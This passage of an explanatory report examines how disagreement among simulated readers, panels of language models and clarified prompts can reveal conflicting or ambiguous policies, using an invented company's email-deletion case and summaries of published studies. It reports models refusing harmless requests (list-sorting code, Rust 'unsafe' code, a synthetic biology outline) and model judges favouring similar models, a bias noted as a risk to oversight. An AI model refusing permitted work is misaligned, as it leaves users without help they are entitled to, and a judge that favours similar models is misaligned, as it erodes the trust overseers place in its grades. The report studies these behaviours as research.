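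Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on speech to test whether the scores matched real disagreement. The policies ranged from a legal test for inciting violence to "The university affirms its commitment to truth." The cases were 20 real controversies rather than generated ones. One involved a professor who endorsed Holocaust denial, and another involved a lecturer who altered a loyalty oath to fit her pacifism. Thirty American adults, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged the cases under each policy. Each participant judged all 20 cases under two policies, so the study needed 300 people. The simulation used 24,000 yes-or-no answers for the same policies and cases.

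The simulated and human scores had a rank correlation of 0.48. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this means that both sets put about two-thirds of policy pairs in the same order of ambiguity. The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only 20 policies, and a standard approximation gives a range from just above zero to nearly 0.8.

The correlation is between policies, each averaged over 20 cases, but an agent has to recognise the particular case that divides people. A simulation could rank the policies fairly well and still be wrong about which cases caused the disagreement. The participants also had to assume that only the policy in front of them was in effect, so the comparison did not test conflicts between policies. To use the method on the valve emails, Calder would have to show each simulated reader both policies and ask what staff must do. Nobody has compared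 that version with human readers.

Dong and colleagues also used the scores to test whether vague rules help people with different views agree, as their defenders often claim. In four online consultations in Taiwan and Austria, more ambiguous proposals did not attract more support from both sides. In a British experiment in which groups discussed political questions, more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones. These are correlations, and the researchers had no human judgments to check the ambiguity scores in either setting. Still, the results give Calder no reason to leave its two policies unreconciled in the hope of pleasing both departments.

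### Asking directly how ambiguous a policy is

Asking a model to rate ambiguity directly would take much less compute. Dong and colleagues tried this with GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and averaged their ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. In one prompt, they asked how clear and specific the text was. In the other, they asked how much people with different values would disagree when applying it, gave three worked examples, and told the model to imagine difficult cases before rating.

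Ratings from the first prompt correlated only weakly with human disagreement. The second prompt described what the simulated readers measure, but it also did much worse than they did. A score based on how concrete the policy's words were had almost no relation to human disagreement.

These results seem at odds with *ConInstruct*, in which the best models usually found contradictory instructions when asked directly. But the conflicts in that test were plain, and judging how much people will disagree over a vague sentence is a different task. Cole and colleagues also tried and failed to have PaLM label questions as ambiguous, so the weak result for direct ratings is not isolated.

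Dong and colleagues then built a set of policies, modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, to mislead the direct ratings. Half the policies sound vague but concern a feature of the cases that everyone identifies in the same way, and the other half sound precise but depend on a term that two groups understand differently. The direct ratings followed the wording, so they ranked the policies in nearly the reverse of the simulated readers' order. The simulated readers ranked the ten vague-sounding policies as the ten least ambiguous.

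This is good evidence that direct ratings can fail to detect ambiguity in a rule that sounds precise. It is weaker evidence for using simulated readers. The researchers described each reader as belonging to a group that understands the disputed term in a particular way, which largely explains why the readers disagreed. As Dong and colleagues say, they designed the set to expose the weaknesses of direct ratings, and someone could probably design another on which their own method fails.

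### Do assigned viewpoints invent disagreement?

In early tests, Dong and colleagues gave a model only a short label for the identity it should adopt when judging a case. The answers stayed in a narrow range, especially for models that don't reason before answering. Adding a description of the person's values and concerns produced more varied judgments. They also turned reasoning off for the final judgments because it tends to make the answers converge.

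These choices all widen the spread, so some of the measured disagreement may come from the method. The instructions make this more likely, because the researchers told the human participants to set aside their own reactions and judge "like a referee applying the rules of a game", but told the simulated readers to answer from their own point of view. In surveys by Farnsworth and colleagues, law students' preferences influenced their readings much more when they gave their own view than when they predicted other people's. A simulated reader with strong interests may likewise report what the person it simulates would want instead of what the policy requires.

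The correlation of 0.48 doesn't show how serious this is, because it only compares rankings. If the simulation doubled the disagreement on every policy, the ranking would be the same. An escalation threshold depends on the level of disagreement, so Calder would have to set it using cases that real people had judged. The scores are also only relative, so 0.6 in one study is not comparable with 0.6 in another.

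They list other limits. The human comparison covers one subject in one country, and political affiliation is only one of the ways readers differ. Earlier research has found that models prompted to act as particular kinds of people do not always answer as those people do, and that the models' answers change with the prompt. The Michigan homeowner is an example of a related problem, because the question about prisons came from a British experiment and the prompt hadn't mentioned the country.

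With only ten of the 30 simulated readers and ten of the 20 cases, the ranking of the speech policies still had an average correlation of 0.87 with the full ranking. But this shows only that the method is consistent, since 30 readers with the same stereotyped views would also give stable scores.

Calder can check for invented disagreement by giving the same simulated readers the settled version of its case, in which a clause says that the deletion request prevails. If a simulated records manager still refuses to delete the emails, the assigned role is overriding the text. If all the readers accept the clause but disagree once it is removed, their disagreement is more likely to reflect the missing clause. Calder could also assign the readers methods of interpretation instead of interests, with one following the exact words of each policy and another its purpose. Their disagreements would be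 closer to the kind Calder wants to detect, although Dong and colleagues did not test this approach.

### Resampling, rewording and simulated readers

A developer can also reword the question between runs, as the insurance study did with nine wordings of each dispute. The three methods differ in what they change between answers.

| Method | What changes | Another possible cause of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
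| Plain resampling | The random choice of words | A high temperature or bad grouping |
| Rewording | The phrasing or order of the prompt | A confusing or leading phrase |
| Simulated readers | The viewpoint or method given to the model | An interest in the outcome |

Resampling the same prompt measures how consistently the model interprets it, so it can reveal that a verdict was nearly random. Rewording the prompt, including swapping Calder's two policies as suggested earlier, tests whether the verdict depends on something irrelevant. A changed verdict does not show that people would disagree, since the models tested on insurance disputes changed their answers even in cases that most people found easy.

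Of the three methods, only simulated readers are meant to represent differences between people. They also need the most queries. Asking thirty readers two questions each takes 60 queries per case, compared with ten for plain resampling. Calder might therefore use simulated readers to examine its policies in advance rather than run them on every request.

All three methods use the same model for every reading. If that model tends to overlook a word, as GPT-4 may have done with "water" in Belinda's insurance policy, it may do so in every sample, under every wording, and in every reader's role.

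## Is disagreement between different models a better signal?

A company can depend less on one model's habits by giving the same case to models from several developers. If one model overlooks a word or always favours privacy, another may not. The comparison would be most useful when each model is confident but their answers conflict, because repeating the question to any one of them would not reveal the disagreement.

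### What a second model adds

The earlier division of disagreement into doubt within readers and difference between them applies to models too. Suppose one model chooses deletion with probability a and another with probability b. One run of each disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). If we subtract the average chance that two runs of the same model disagree, what remains is exactly

(a − b)².

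Here are three invented pairs of models.

| Chance that each model chooses deletion | Two runs of one model disagree (average) | One run of each disagree | Added by the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 18% | 18% | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 34% | 50% | 16 points |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 18% | 82% | 64 points |

A second model that leans the same way adds nothing, however different its developer or design.

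In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of disagreement on the same material. They study "constitutions", lists of written principles for choosing the better of two chatbot replies. One principle favours the reply with more detailed, actionable steps. Six models read pairs of replies and decided, one principle at a time, whether the principle applied and which reply it favoured.

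When two different models both thought that a principle applied, they favoured the same reply 72.2% of the time. A single model asked repeatedly did so 80.5% of the time. Disagreement was therefore about 28% between models and about 20% within one model, so most of the disagreement appeared even without a second model. By the formula above, the extra eight points correspond to a typical gap of about 0.29 between two models' probabilities. This figure is rough because the researchers counted only votes where both models thought the principle applied.

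The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, caused some of the extra disagreement. The published agreement rates average about 66% for pairs that include it and about 75% for pairs among the other five models. The closest pair, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o, agreed in 80% of cases, about as often as a single model agreed with itself.

This comparison concerns single principles, not conflicts between them. Tomov and colleagues' comparison of three models used factual questions with several right answers. Neither shows which signal would be better at finding a conflict between two policies. More disagreement is a better signal only if it is concentrated in contested cases, and Clifford and colleagues had no human readers to identify those cases.

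### Twelve models and conflicting values

The closest evidence on conflicts comes from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. The researchers used disagreement between models to look for places where a specification contradicts itself or leaves a question open.

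The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that appeared in real conversations with Claude, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a model wrote a user request that forces an assistant to trade one value against the other. In one, a user has to address the board in half an hour and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. They also had models rewrite each request so that the user clearly leaned towards one value. This produced over 410,000 scenarios.

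Twelve models replied to each request: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale of possible replies for each value, from 0 for a reply that strongly opposes it to 6 for one that strongly favours it. A second automated step matched the actual replies to points on the scale. The disagreement score for a request is

D = max(SD₁, SD₂),

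where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. If six models score 5 on a value and six score 1, its standard deviation is 2. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A standard deviation can't exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest scores, so at least two models must then be three or more points apart.

Most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 of 300,000 varied scenarios. The researchers wrote the scenarios to be difficult, so this share doesn't show how often models disagree in ordinary use.

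Next, they tested whether disagreement pointed to problems in OpenAI's specification, which they describe as the only detailed public one. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) graded replies from OpenAI's five models. Each grader read the whole specification, the request and the reply, then labelled the reply compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A reply failed if a majority of the graders labelled it non-compliant or ambiguous.

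| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five replies passed | Some passed, some failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

All five replies failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most and in 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

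### Does shared failure mean that the specification is at fault?

Zhang and colleagues argue that disagreement between models often shows when a conflict between rules needs a human decision. Five very different replies cover more of the possible responses than five similar ones, so if the specification is clear, at least one should comply with it. If none does, perhaps no reply could. In one of their examples, a user asks for information that might be dangerous but could also serve legitimate research. Giving it breaks the specification's safety principles, while refusing breaks the principle of assuming good intentions.

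The failures do cluster in particular scenarios. In the last row of the table, all five replies failed in 5.1% of scenarios. If each reply had failed independently, at the rate needed for 82% of scenarios to contain a failure, that figure would have been about 0.2%. Something about those requests made every reply fail. The cause could be a contradiction in the specification, but the request could also have led all five models into the same bad behaviour, or the graders might have objected to any reply.

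The grading makes it hard to tell these explanations apart. A reply could fail because the graders found it ambiguous, so five failed replies aren't necessarily five violations. The graders also often disagreed. Pairs of graders gave the same verdict about 72% of the time, but they would have agreed about 52% of the time by chance, given that they failed about 40% of replies on average. This gives a Fleiss' kappa of (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers counted a reply as failed if any one grader failed it, the share of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five replies failed rose from 9.7% to 49.4%.

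One of the graders, o3, also wrote some of the replies, so it could have been lenient towards OpenAI's models. But it failed 35.5% of replies, close to the 36.5% that Gemini failed, while Claude failed 48.1%. A bigger concern is that two graders might misread a principle in the same way, which would make a clear specification look faulty. The researchers read examples and judged that most disagreements between graders came from different interpretations, not carelessness. They didn't report how often people would have agreed with the majority verdict.

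A scenario in which all five replies fail is therefore a good candidate for a person to review, but the 9.7% is not a count of contradictions. The middle column of the table matters more for an escalation trigger. In 77% of the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models, the graders passed some replies and failed others. As far as the graders could tell, the specification separated acceptable replies from unacceptable ones, and some models had got it wrong. In Calder's settled version, if two of five models would keep the valve emails, those two have misread the clause and the legal team has nothing to decide.

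Models can also disagree when the rules allow more than one acceptable response. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence from household items, all five OpenAI models refused. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternative, so the replies received very different scores even though they all passed. A panel of models should therefore compare only the verdicts, as with repeated answers from one model.

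The graders' disagreements with each other are closer to what Calder needs to detect, because all three judged the same reply under the same specification. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. o3 passed the reply because it contained nothing false. Claude failed it because leaving out well-established theories went against the specification's emphasis on factual accuracy. The two graders disagree about what the principle requires, and the developer could settle that by adding a sentence to the specification.

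### Some disagreement is about how to read, not what the text says

He and colleagues, whose panel of model interpreters was described earlier, studied single rules. They rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude as requirements, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open models from Alibaba, Meta and Google then judged whether chatbot replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule.

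For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, one about recognising a right to universal equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. However, a single dissent can be common even when judges mostly agree. If each of five judges independently gives the usual verdict 87% of the time, all five agree in only half the cases.

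Many of these rules probably had little to do with the conversations. A reply that fixes a spreadsheet neither recognises nor denies a right to equality, and a judge could count that as either compliance or failure. Another experiment by He and colleagues suggests that this ambiguity adds to disagreement. They had software reword rules to reduce disagreement among twelve readers, all simulated by one model. A rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty became a rule that it must not "promote or condone" them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. The spreadsheet reply clearly satisfies the second wording.

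Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected changes saw no substantial shift in meaning. Still, the new wording requires less than the old one. Calder could likewise make its models agree by weakening its retention policy, but the company might not want the weaker policy.

He and colleagues also tested whether giving every judge the same method of interpretation would reduce disagreement. They used the five most disputed rules, 5,000 conversations and twelve methods adapted from legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly, close to its words, or broadly, in light of its purpose. For all five rules, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the prompt included no method.

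Part of the disagreement therefore came from how the judges read the rule, not only from its text. Many of the methods helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. He and colleagues chose these rules because they were the most disputed, so the effect may be smaller for clearer rules.

A shared method of interpretation makes the judges more consistent, but it doesn't show that their verdict is right. If Calder's panel chose deletion under a narrow reading and retention under a purpose-based reading, the head of compliance could settle many cases at once by choosing between the two methods.

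### Which principle prevails?

He and colleagues tested one rule at a time, so no judge had to decide which of two rules should win. Clifford and colleagues examined that step separately. They gave constitutions of 30 principles to "executors", their term for procedures that use the principles to choose between two replies. One executor was a language model that read the whole list and chose a reply. Another took a separate verdict on each principle and chose the reply that more verdicts favoured.

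With the same constitution, these two executors agreed on 73% of choices, compared with 50% by chance. This figure compares a model's overall judgment with a count of votes, so it doesn't measure agreement between two models. Agreement rose to 78% after the researchers made the principles clearer.

A comparison between two simple executors isolates the problem better. Majority voting counts every principle that applies. Priority voting follows only the applicable principle that had best predicted people's choices in earlier data. Both used the same verdicts on the individual principles, yet they agreed on only 83% of choices. In the other 17%, the outcome depended entirely on how the principles were combined, which the constitution didn't specify.

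Calder's policies have this gap in its simplest form. The privacy policy favours deleting the emails and the retention policy favours keeping them, so counting the policies on each side gives a tie. If five models all choose deletion, each must have put the privacy policy first, a priority the company never wrote down. Their agreement might mean that this priority is obvious, or that they all learned it in training.

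### Why agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement

If a case divides readers evenly between deletion and retention, five judges deciding independently have a 1 in 32 chance of all choosing deletion and the same chance of all choosing retention, so they are unanimous about 6% of the time. If similar training leads all five to the same reading in half of such cases, and they decide independently in the other half, they are unanimous about 53% of the time.

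| Judges | Unanimous on an even split if independent | Unanimous if they share a reading half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 63% |
| 5 | 6% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 50% |

Adding judges helps greatly if they are independent. But if they all share a reading half the time, the chance that they all agree stays at 50% or more, however many judges are added.

In an earlier example, five readers who independently agreed raised the probability that a text was clear from 50% to 93%. If the readers share a reading half the time, their agreement raises it to only 63%, while a split among them raises the probability that the text is contested from 50% to 81%. Shared training can easily produce agreement even when the text is unclear, but it tends to suppress disagreement, so a split that occurs anyway is more informative than agreement. These figures assume that contested and clear cases are equally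 common. At a company where most requests are routine, most splits could still come from clear cases.

The overlap in real models' errors is easiest to measure on questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two accurate models often agree because both are right. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

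Pairs of models shared more errors if they came from the same developer or had the same underlying design. Pairs in which both models were accurate also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and design. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. A company therefore can't establish that two models are independent by checking who sells them.

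The same researchers simulated firms that screened job applicants with language models and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants received no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random and independently, only 0.3% would have received none. Weak applications account for some of the difference, since sensible firms should often reject the same people. But the simulation shows that the judgments of 20 separate firms can be far from independent.

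Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options, they would both be right by chance on 64% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so chance agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is about 0.42. The full measure uses each model's probabilities for the options, so it also captures differences in confidence.

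The researchers divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. The researchers warn that this could undermine juries of models, whose members should be independent. Even after accounting for accuracy, they found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

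Neither study tested interpretation, so how much models share the same leanings on contested rules is unknown. On a factual question, every model may choose the same wrong option because it looks plausible, but this has no exact equivalent when two policies conflict. Still, the results from He and colleagues show some sign of a shared tendency. When narrow and broad readings led to opposite verdicts, all five judges leaned towards the broad reading on average.

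Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which models agree despite a possible conflict between rules. A user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, and all five OpenAI models refused. The graders marked the refusals as failures because, under the specification, models should also present views from any part of the spectrum of opinion. The researchers see a tension between that principle and the one on factual accuracy, though one could argue that accuracy should clearly take priority. Either way, a trigger based on disagreement would not have sent the case to a human, and five models from one developer were unlikely to disagree about it.

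Shared documents can have the same effect as shared training. If nobody gives the panel access to Calder's contract database, all five models may assume that the customer's contract has ended and agree on a guess.

### When models disagree although the rules are clear

The opposite error occurs when models disagree because their developers made different choices. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, Claude models more often gave priority to ethical responsibility, Gemini to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to efficiency. Even if Calder's policies were clear, a panel of such models might divide over a deletion request because one developer trained its model to be cautious about destroying records and another trained its model to do what the user asks.

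The researchers also looked for outliers, meaning replies that differed by at least four points from those of at least nine of the other eleven models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most. Grok sometimes complied where the others held back, for instance by telling an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to be stricter. It was one of three older Claude models that wouldn't simply hand over code for sorting a list of numbers, because the user needed it for an assignment. Neither example suggests that people would find the case ambiguous.

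Software outside the models can even cause a split between them. Claude Opus 4 refused a request to outline a course of study in synthetic biology, while Claude Sonnet 4 complied. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to a separate filter that blocks material on biological weapons. Anyone who counted the refusal as Opus 4's interpretation of the rules would have mistaken the filter's false alarm for a disagreement between the models.

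A weak model can also create disagreement by misreading clear text, as GPT-5.4-nano's low agreement with the other models suggests. But larger models sometimes misread requests that smaller ones read correctly. When a user asked for code that used Rust's "unsafe" feature, an ordinary part of the language, the larger models refused, while the smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless.

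Calder can look for these causes by giving the panel the settled version of the case, in which a clause gives the deletion request priority. A model that still votes to keep the emails is following its own preference or has misread the clause. If it does this across many settled cases, Calder should replace it or give its vote less weight. Calder should not drop a model just because it often dissents, since it may be the only one that detects a real conflict.

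### Choosing a panel

For most companies, a few capable models from different developers will probably be more useful than a large panel of closely related models. A second version of the same model adds little independent judgment. A much weaker model will disagree more often, but much of that disagreement will come from its own errors. The most capable models also tend to make similar mistakes, so a company will have to accept less capability or less independence than it would like.

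Calder could check whether the models err independently by giving each one the same 200 requests with known answers and counting how often two models make the same mistake. If two models nearly always fail together, they should count as roughly one vote. Shared mistakes don't guarantee that the models would also agree on genuine conflicts, but they are better evidence than who developed the models.

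Asking each model twice makes a split easier to interpret. If three of five models choose deletion in both runs and the other two choose retention in both, the split is between the models. If most of the models change their verdict between runs, the disagreement is largely the same uncertainty that repeating one model would reveal. Asking five models twice takes ten queries, the same number as the plain resampling described earlier. Two runs give little information about any single case, but over a few hundred cases they show how much disagreement a second model adds beyond what repeating the first would produce.

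Every model should also see the same policies, facts and instructions, in the same order, since the order alone can change a verdict.

Using a panel instead of a single model would mean sending a customer's emails to several more companies just after she asked Calder to delete them. Calder could avoid this by removing names and other details first, or by running open models on its own computers. Or it could use the panel in advance on invented cases, as suggested for simulated readers, while it drafts or revises its policies.

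## Can an unclear rule be told apart from missing knowledge?

When an agent's answers vary, the company needs to know why. If a fact is missing, someone should look it up, but if two policies conflict, someone with authority should decide between them. Researchers have tried to separate similar causes of uncertainty using trivia, medical questions, short task instructions, single sentences and online comments. None of the experiments below gave a model two conflicting policies.

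Statisticians traditionally divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the world, so no amount of learning removes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information reduces it. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) counts ambiguous questions as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. For example, nobody can confidently answer "Who is the president of this country?" without knowing which country the speaker means. If a model is unsure of the answer to "What is 2+3?" because it hasn't learned to add, its uncertainty is epistemic.

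The usual way to measure the two kinds is to put the same question to several models. Let pₖ be model k's probabilities for the possible answers, p̄ the average of these probabilities across n models, and H the entropy. Then

H(p̄) = (1/n) × Σ H(pₖ) + D.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The sum on the right is the average entropy within each model, usually labeled aleatoric, and D is the disagreement between the models, usually labeled epistemic. Mathematicians call D the mutual information because it measures how much knowing which model gave the answer helps to predict it. The conflict score introduced earlier splits the same way, into doubt within readers and difference between them.

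Suppose two models predict whether a fair coin will land heads, and both give a probability of 0.5. The total entropy is 1, and each model's own entropy is also 1, so D is 0. Suppose the same models also predict whether Ann or Ben last serviced a boiler, and one gives Ann a probability of 0.95 while the other gives her 0.05. The average probability is again 0.5 and the total entropy is still 1, but each model's own entropy is only 0.29, so D is 0.71. The labels fit both cases, since nobody can predict the coin toss and the service record would show who serviced the boiler.

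Hou and colleagues state the assumption behind the labels. Training pushes each model towards the true probabilities, so models that have learned a subject well should agree, and any doubt they still share must come from the question. Models that have learned it badly make different mistakes, so they disagree.

### When the labels suggest the wrong remedy

This assumption fails for Calder's valve emails. In the genuine conflict, one model might give deletion a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05. These are the same numbers as for Ann and Ben, so the formula labels most of the uncertainty epistemic, which implies that more information would reduce it. But both models already have both policies and every relevant fact. They disagree because each confidently interprets the policies differently, and only a ruling would resolve that.

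In the missing-fact version, both models might give deletion a probability of 0.5 because neither knows whether the customer's contract has ended. These are the same probabilities as in the coin example, so the formula classifies the uncertainty as aleatoric, even though checking the contract database would remove it.

The epistemic label can be defended. If informed readers split evenly over whether to delete the emails, a model that had learned this would give deletion a probability of 0.5, so both models do lack knowledge about how readers judge the case. Giving them that knowledge would make their doubt accurate, but the two policies would still conflict.

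Part of the difficulty comes from how reducible and irreducible uncertainty are defined. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work by Hüllermeier and Waegeman in treating both as relative to a setting, which includes the information a model receives and the answers it can give. Two groups may overlap on one measurement so that no model can separate them, but a second measurement may separate them completely, and the uncertainty that looked irreducible turns out to be reducible. Similarly, an agent that can read only Calder's mailbox cannot find out about the contract, but its doubt becomes reducible once it has access to the database. A written ruling also makes the doubt in the genuine conflict reducible.

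*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) argues that the division does not help developers of agents that interact with people over several turns. The objection is persuasive here because an agent can open a record or ask someone, as well as report how uncertain it is. Calder mainly needs to know whether a record or a decision would remove the doubt, and can't learn that from either label.

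### Clarify the question and see whether the answer changes

Hou and colleagues kept the formula but replaced the several models with several clarified versions of the question. A language model first writes the clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US." The answering model then answers each clarified version ten times, and another prompt groups the answers by meaning. D now measures how much the answers differ between clarifications, so it indicates ambiguity in the question. Hou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining entropy, which is the average entropy within the clarified versions, to missing knowledge. With several models, the two terms had the opposite interpretations.

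They had first tried the usual approach with ChatGPT, using five sets of worked examples in the prompt in place of five models. The term meant to indicate ambiguity averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions.

Their main test used 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of questions that people typed into Google, with labels for the ambiguous ones. A second test used AmbigInst, a set of task instructions that ChatGPT helped write. The table gives each signal's AUROC for ranking ambiguous inputs above clear ones.

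| Signal of ambiguity | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of repeated answers | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Clarifications that a model wrote | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Clarifications supplied with the dataset | 0.898 | 0.967 |

The weak results in the first two rows match those of Cole and colleagues, who also failed to detect ambiguity from repeated answers. Tomov and colleagues proved that a model's answer probabilities for a single input cannot reveal ambiguity. Clarification has an advantage because it collects answers to several different inputs.

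The gap between the last two rows shows that writing the right clarifications is the hard part. Many of AmbigQA's ambiguities become clear only after someone reads a Wikipedia page or two, whereas the researchers made those in AmbigInst explicit. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer ones may write better clarifications.

Hou and colleagues also ran the method again on inputs they had already clarified, and the ambiguity score dropped sharply. Calder could use this check on a draft clause to see whether the new wording leaves anything else unclear.

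### A missing fact or a missing clause?

To apply the idea to the valve emails, Calder could prepare two sets of clarifications. One set varies the fact, with the customer's contract either ended or still open. The other varies the rule, adding a clause that puts either the deletion request or the retention period first. Each clause must be compatible with the existing policies. This is how a reliable agent should respond, though nobody has tested it.

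| Version | Vary the contract status | Vary the priority clause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by a clause | Verdict stays the same | Verdict stays the same | Delete the emails |
| Contract status missing | Verdict changes | Verdict stays the same for a given status | Check the database |
| Genuine conflict | Verdict stays the same | Verdict changes | Ask for a ruling |

The agent should first look up the missing fact. If the policies then give a firm verdict, it can act. If the verdict still depends on which priority clause someone adds, the company needs to decide which policy takes priority.

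This test can work even if the agent is confident. Suppose the agent gives deletion a probability of 0.95 in the genuine conflict, so ten repeated runs would probably all choose deletion. If someone then adds a clause that puts retention first, the agent should switch to keeping the emails. The switch would show that its confidence depended on a priority that Calder never wrote down.

The model that writes the clauses may have the same habit, though. If 95 of every 100 clauses it writes favour deletion, and the agent always follows the clause it is given, D is only 0.29, compared with 1 for an even mixture. Calder could require one clause for each side, but the agent might then follow a new retention clause even in the settled version, where it contradicts the existing clause. Every case would then look ambiguous.

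So someone has to decide which clauses the policies allow. That is easy in the settled version, because the existing clause is explicit. In harder cases, the decision requires interpreting the policies, so the method leaves the difficulty to whoever chooses the clauses. Hou and colleagues' example about the president avoids this problem because each clarification picks out something the speaker could have meant, whereas a priority clause can change the rule.

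### What clarification does for human readers

If people disagree because of the wording, clarifying it should also make them agree. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, tested this with pairs of sentences. Nine crowdworkers judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. Given "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are not a couple", four saw a contradiction and five thought the first left the second open. When the researchers changed the first sentence to say they are married to each other, all nine saw a contradiction.

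Across all the ambiguous examples, agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.12 for the original sentences and 0.67 for the clarified ones. The workers also accepted about 97% of the true alternative readings as possible, so most people could recognise a second reading once shown it. But they also accepted 47% of the false readings, which were often close paraphrases of the original.

Calder could use this by showing a member of its legal team both readings of the policies and asking whether each is possible, instead of asking only for a verdict. A person would still need to write or check the readings. In the same study, crowdworkers judged the readings GPT-4 wrote correct in only 32% of cases, compared with about 90% for those written by linguists.

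People can also disagree because nobody has told them which standard to apply. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tried separate remedies for individual doubt and for disagreement between people. Crowdworkers rated the similarity of 50 pairs of words and the toxicity of 50 online comments, and about five people rated each item. Each person marked the range of ratings they found acceptable instead of a single number. A wide range indicated doubt, which Chen and Zhang call ambiguity. Ranges that overlapped less than expected by chance indicated disagreement.

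New raters then judged the same items with extra help. Some saw more context, such as the comment that a possibly toxic reply was answering. Others saw guidelines that a separate group of workers had written after discussing their differences. One guideline was that statements about policies, as opposed to people, are not toxic.

| Items | Remedy | Effect on word pairs | Effect on comments |
|---|---|---|---|
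| The 10% with the most ambiguity | Context | Ambiguity fell 21.4% | Ambiguity fell 25.7% |
| The 10% with the most disagreement | Guidelines from discussion | Disagreement fell 22.2% | Disagreement fell 11.2% |

Each of these groups contained only five items, and items with very high scores tend to score lower the second time anyway. But guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity in the most ambiguous items, and context did not significantly reduce disagreement in the most disputed ones. Chance would have lowered the scores with either remedy, so it probably doesn't explain the whole result.

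The remedies had side effects. When every item came with context, average disagreement rose by about 2% for word pairs and 3.5% for comments, though neither rise met the researchers' standard for statistical significance. On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines significantly increased ambiguity, perhaps because they gave people more to consider. When Chen and Zhang simulated applying a remedy only to the most uncertain items, both averages fell, but not significantly.

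For Calder, the contract's status corresponds to context, and a ruling on priority to a guideline. The experiment concerned vague standards, not conflicts between rules, but it is the most direct evidence here that the two kinds of human doubt respond to different remedies. Chen and Zhang dealt with ambiguity first because earlier research had found that discussion can fail when context is missing. Calder has the same reason to check its database before it asks for a ruling. The ruling may raise new doubts. If the head of compliance writes that deletion prevails "unless there is a dispute", staff will have to decide what counts as a dispute.

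### Signs of ambiguity inside a model

All the methods so far use what a model writes or the probabilities of its words. A developer with access to an open model can also read its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite clear medical exam questions to be vague, by leaving out details, using broader words or introducing a mild contradiction. They then trained a probe to tell the original questions from the vague ones. The probe is a simple formula that weights the activations and turns them into a score between 0 and 1.

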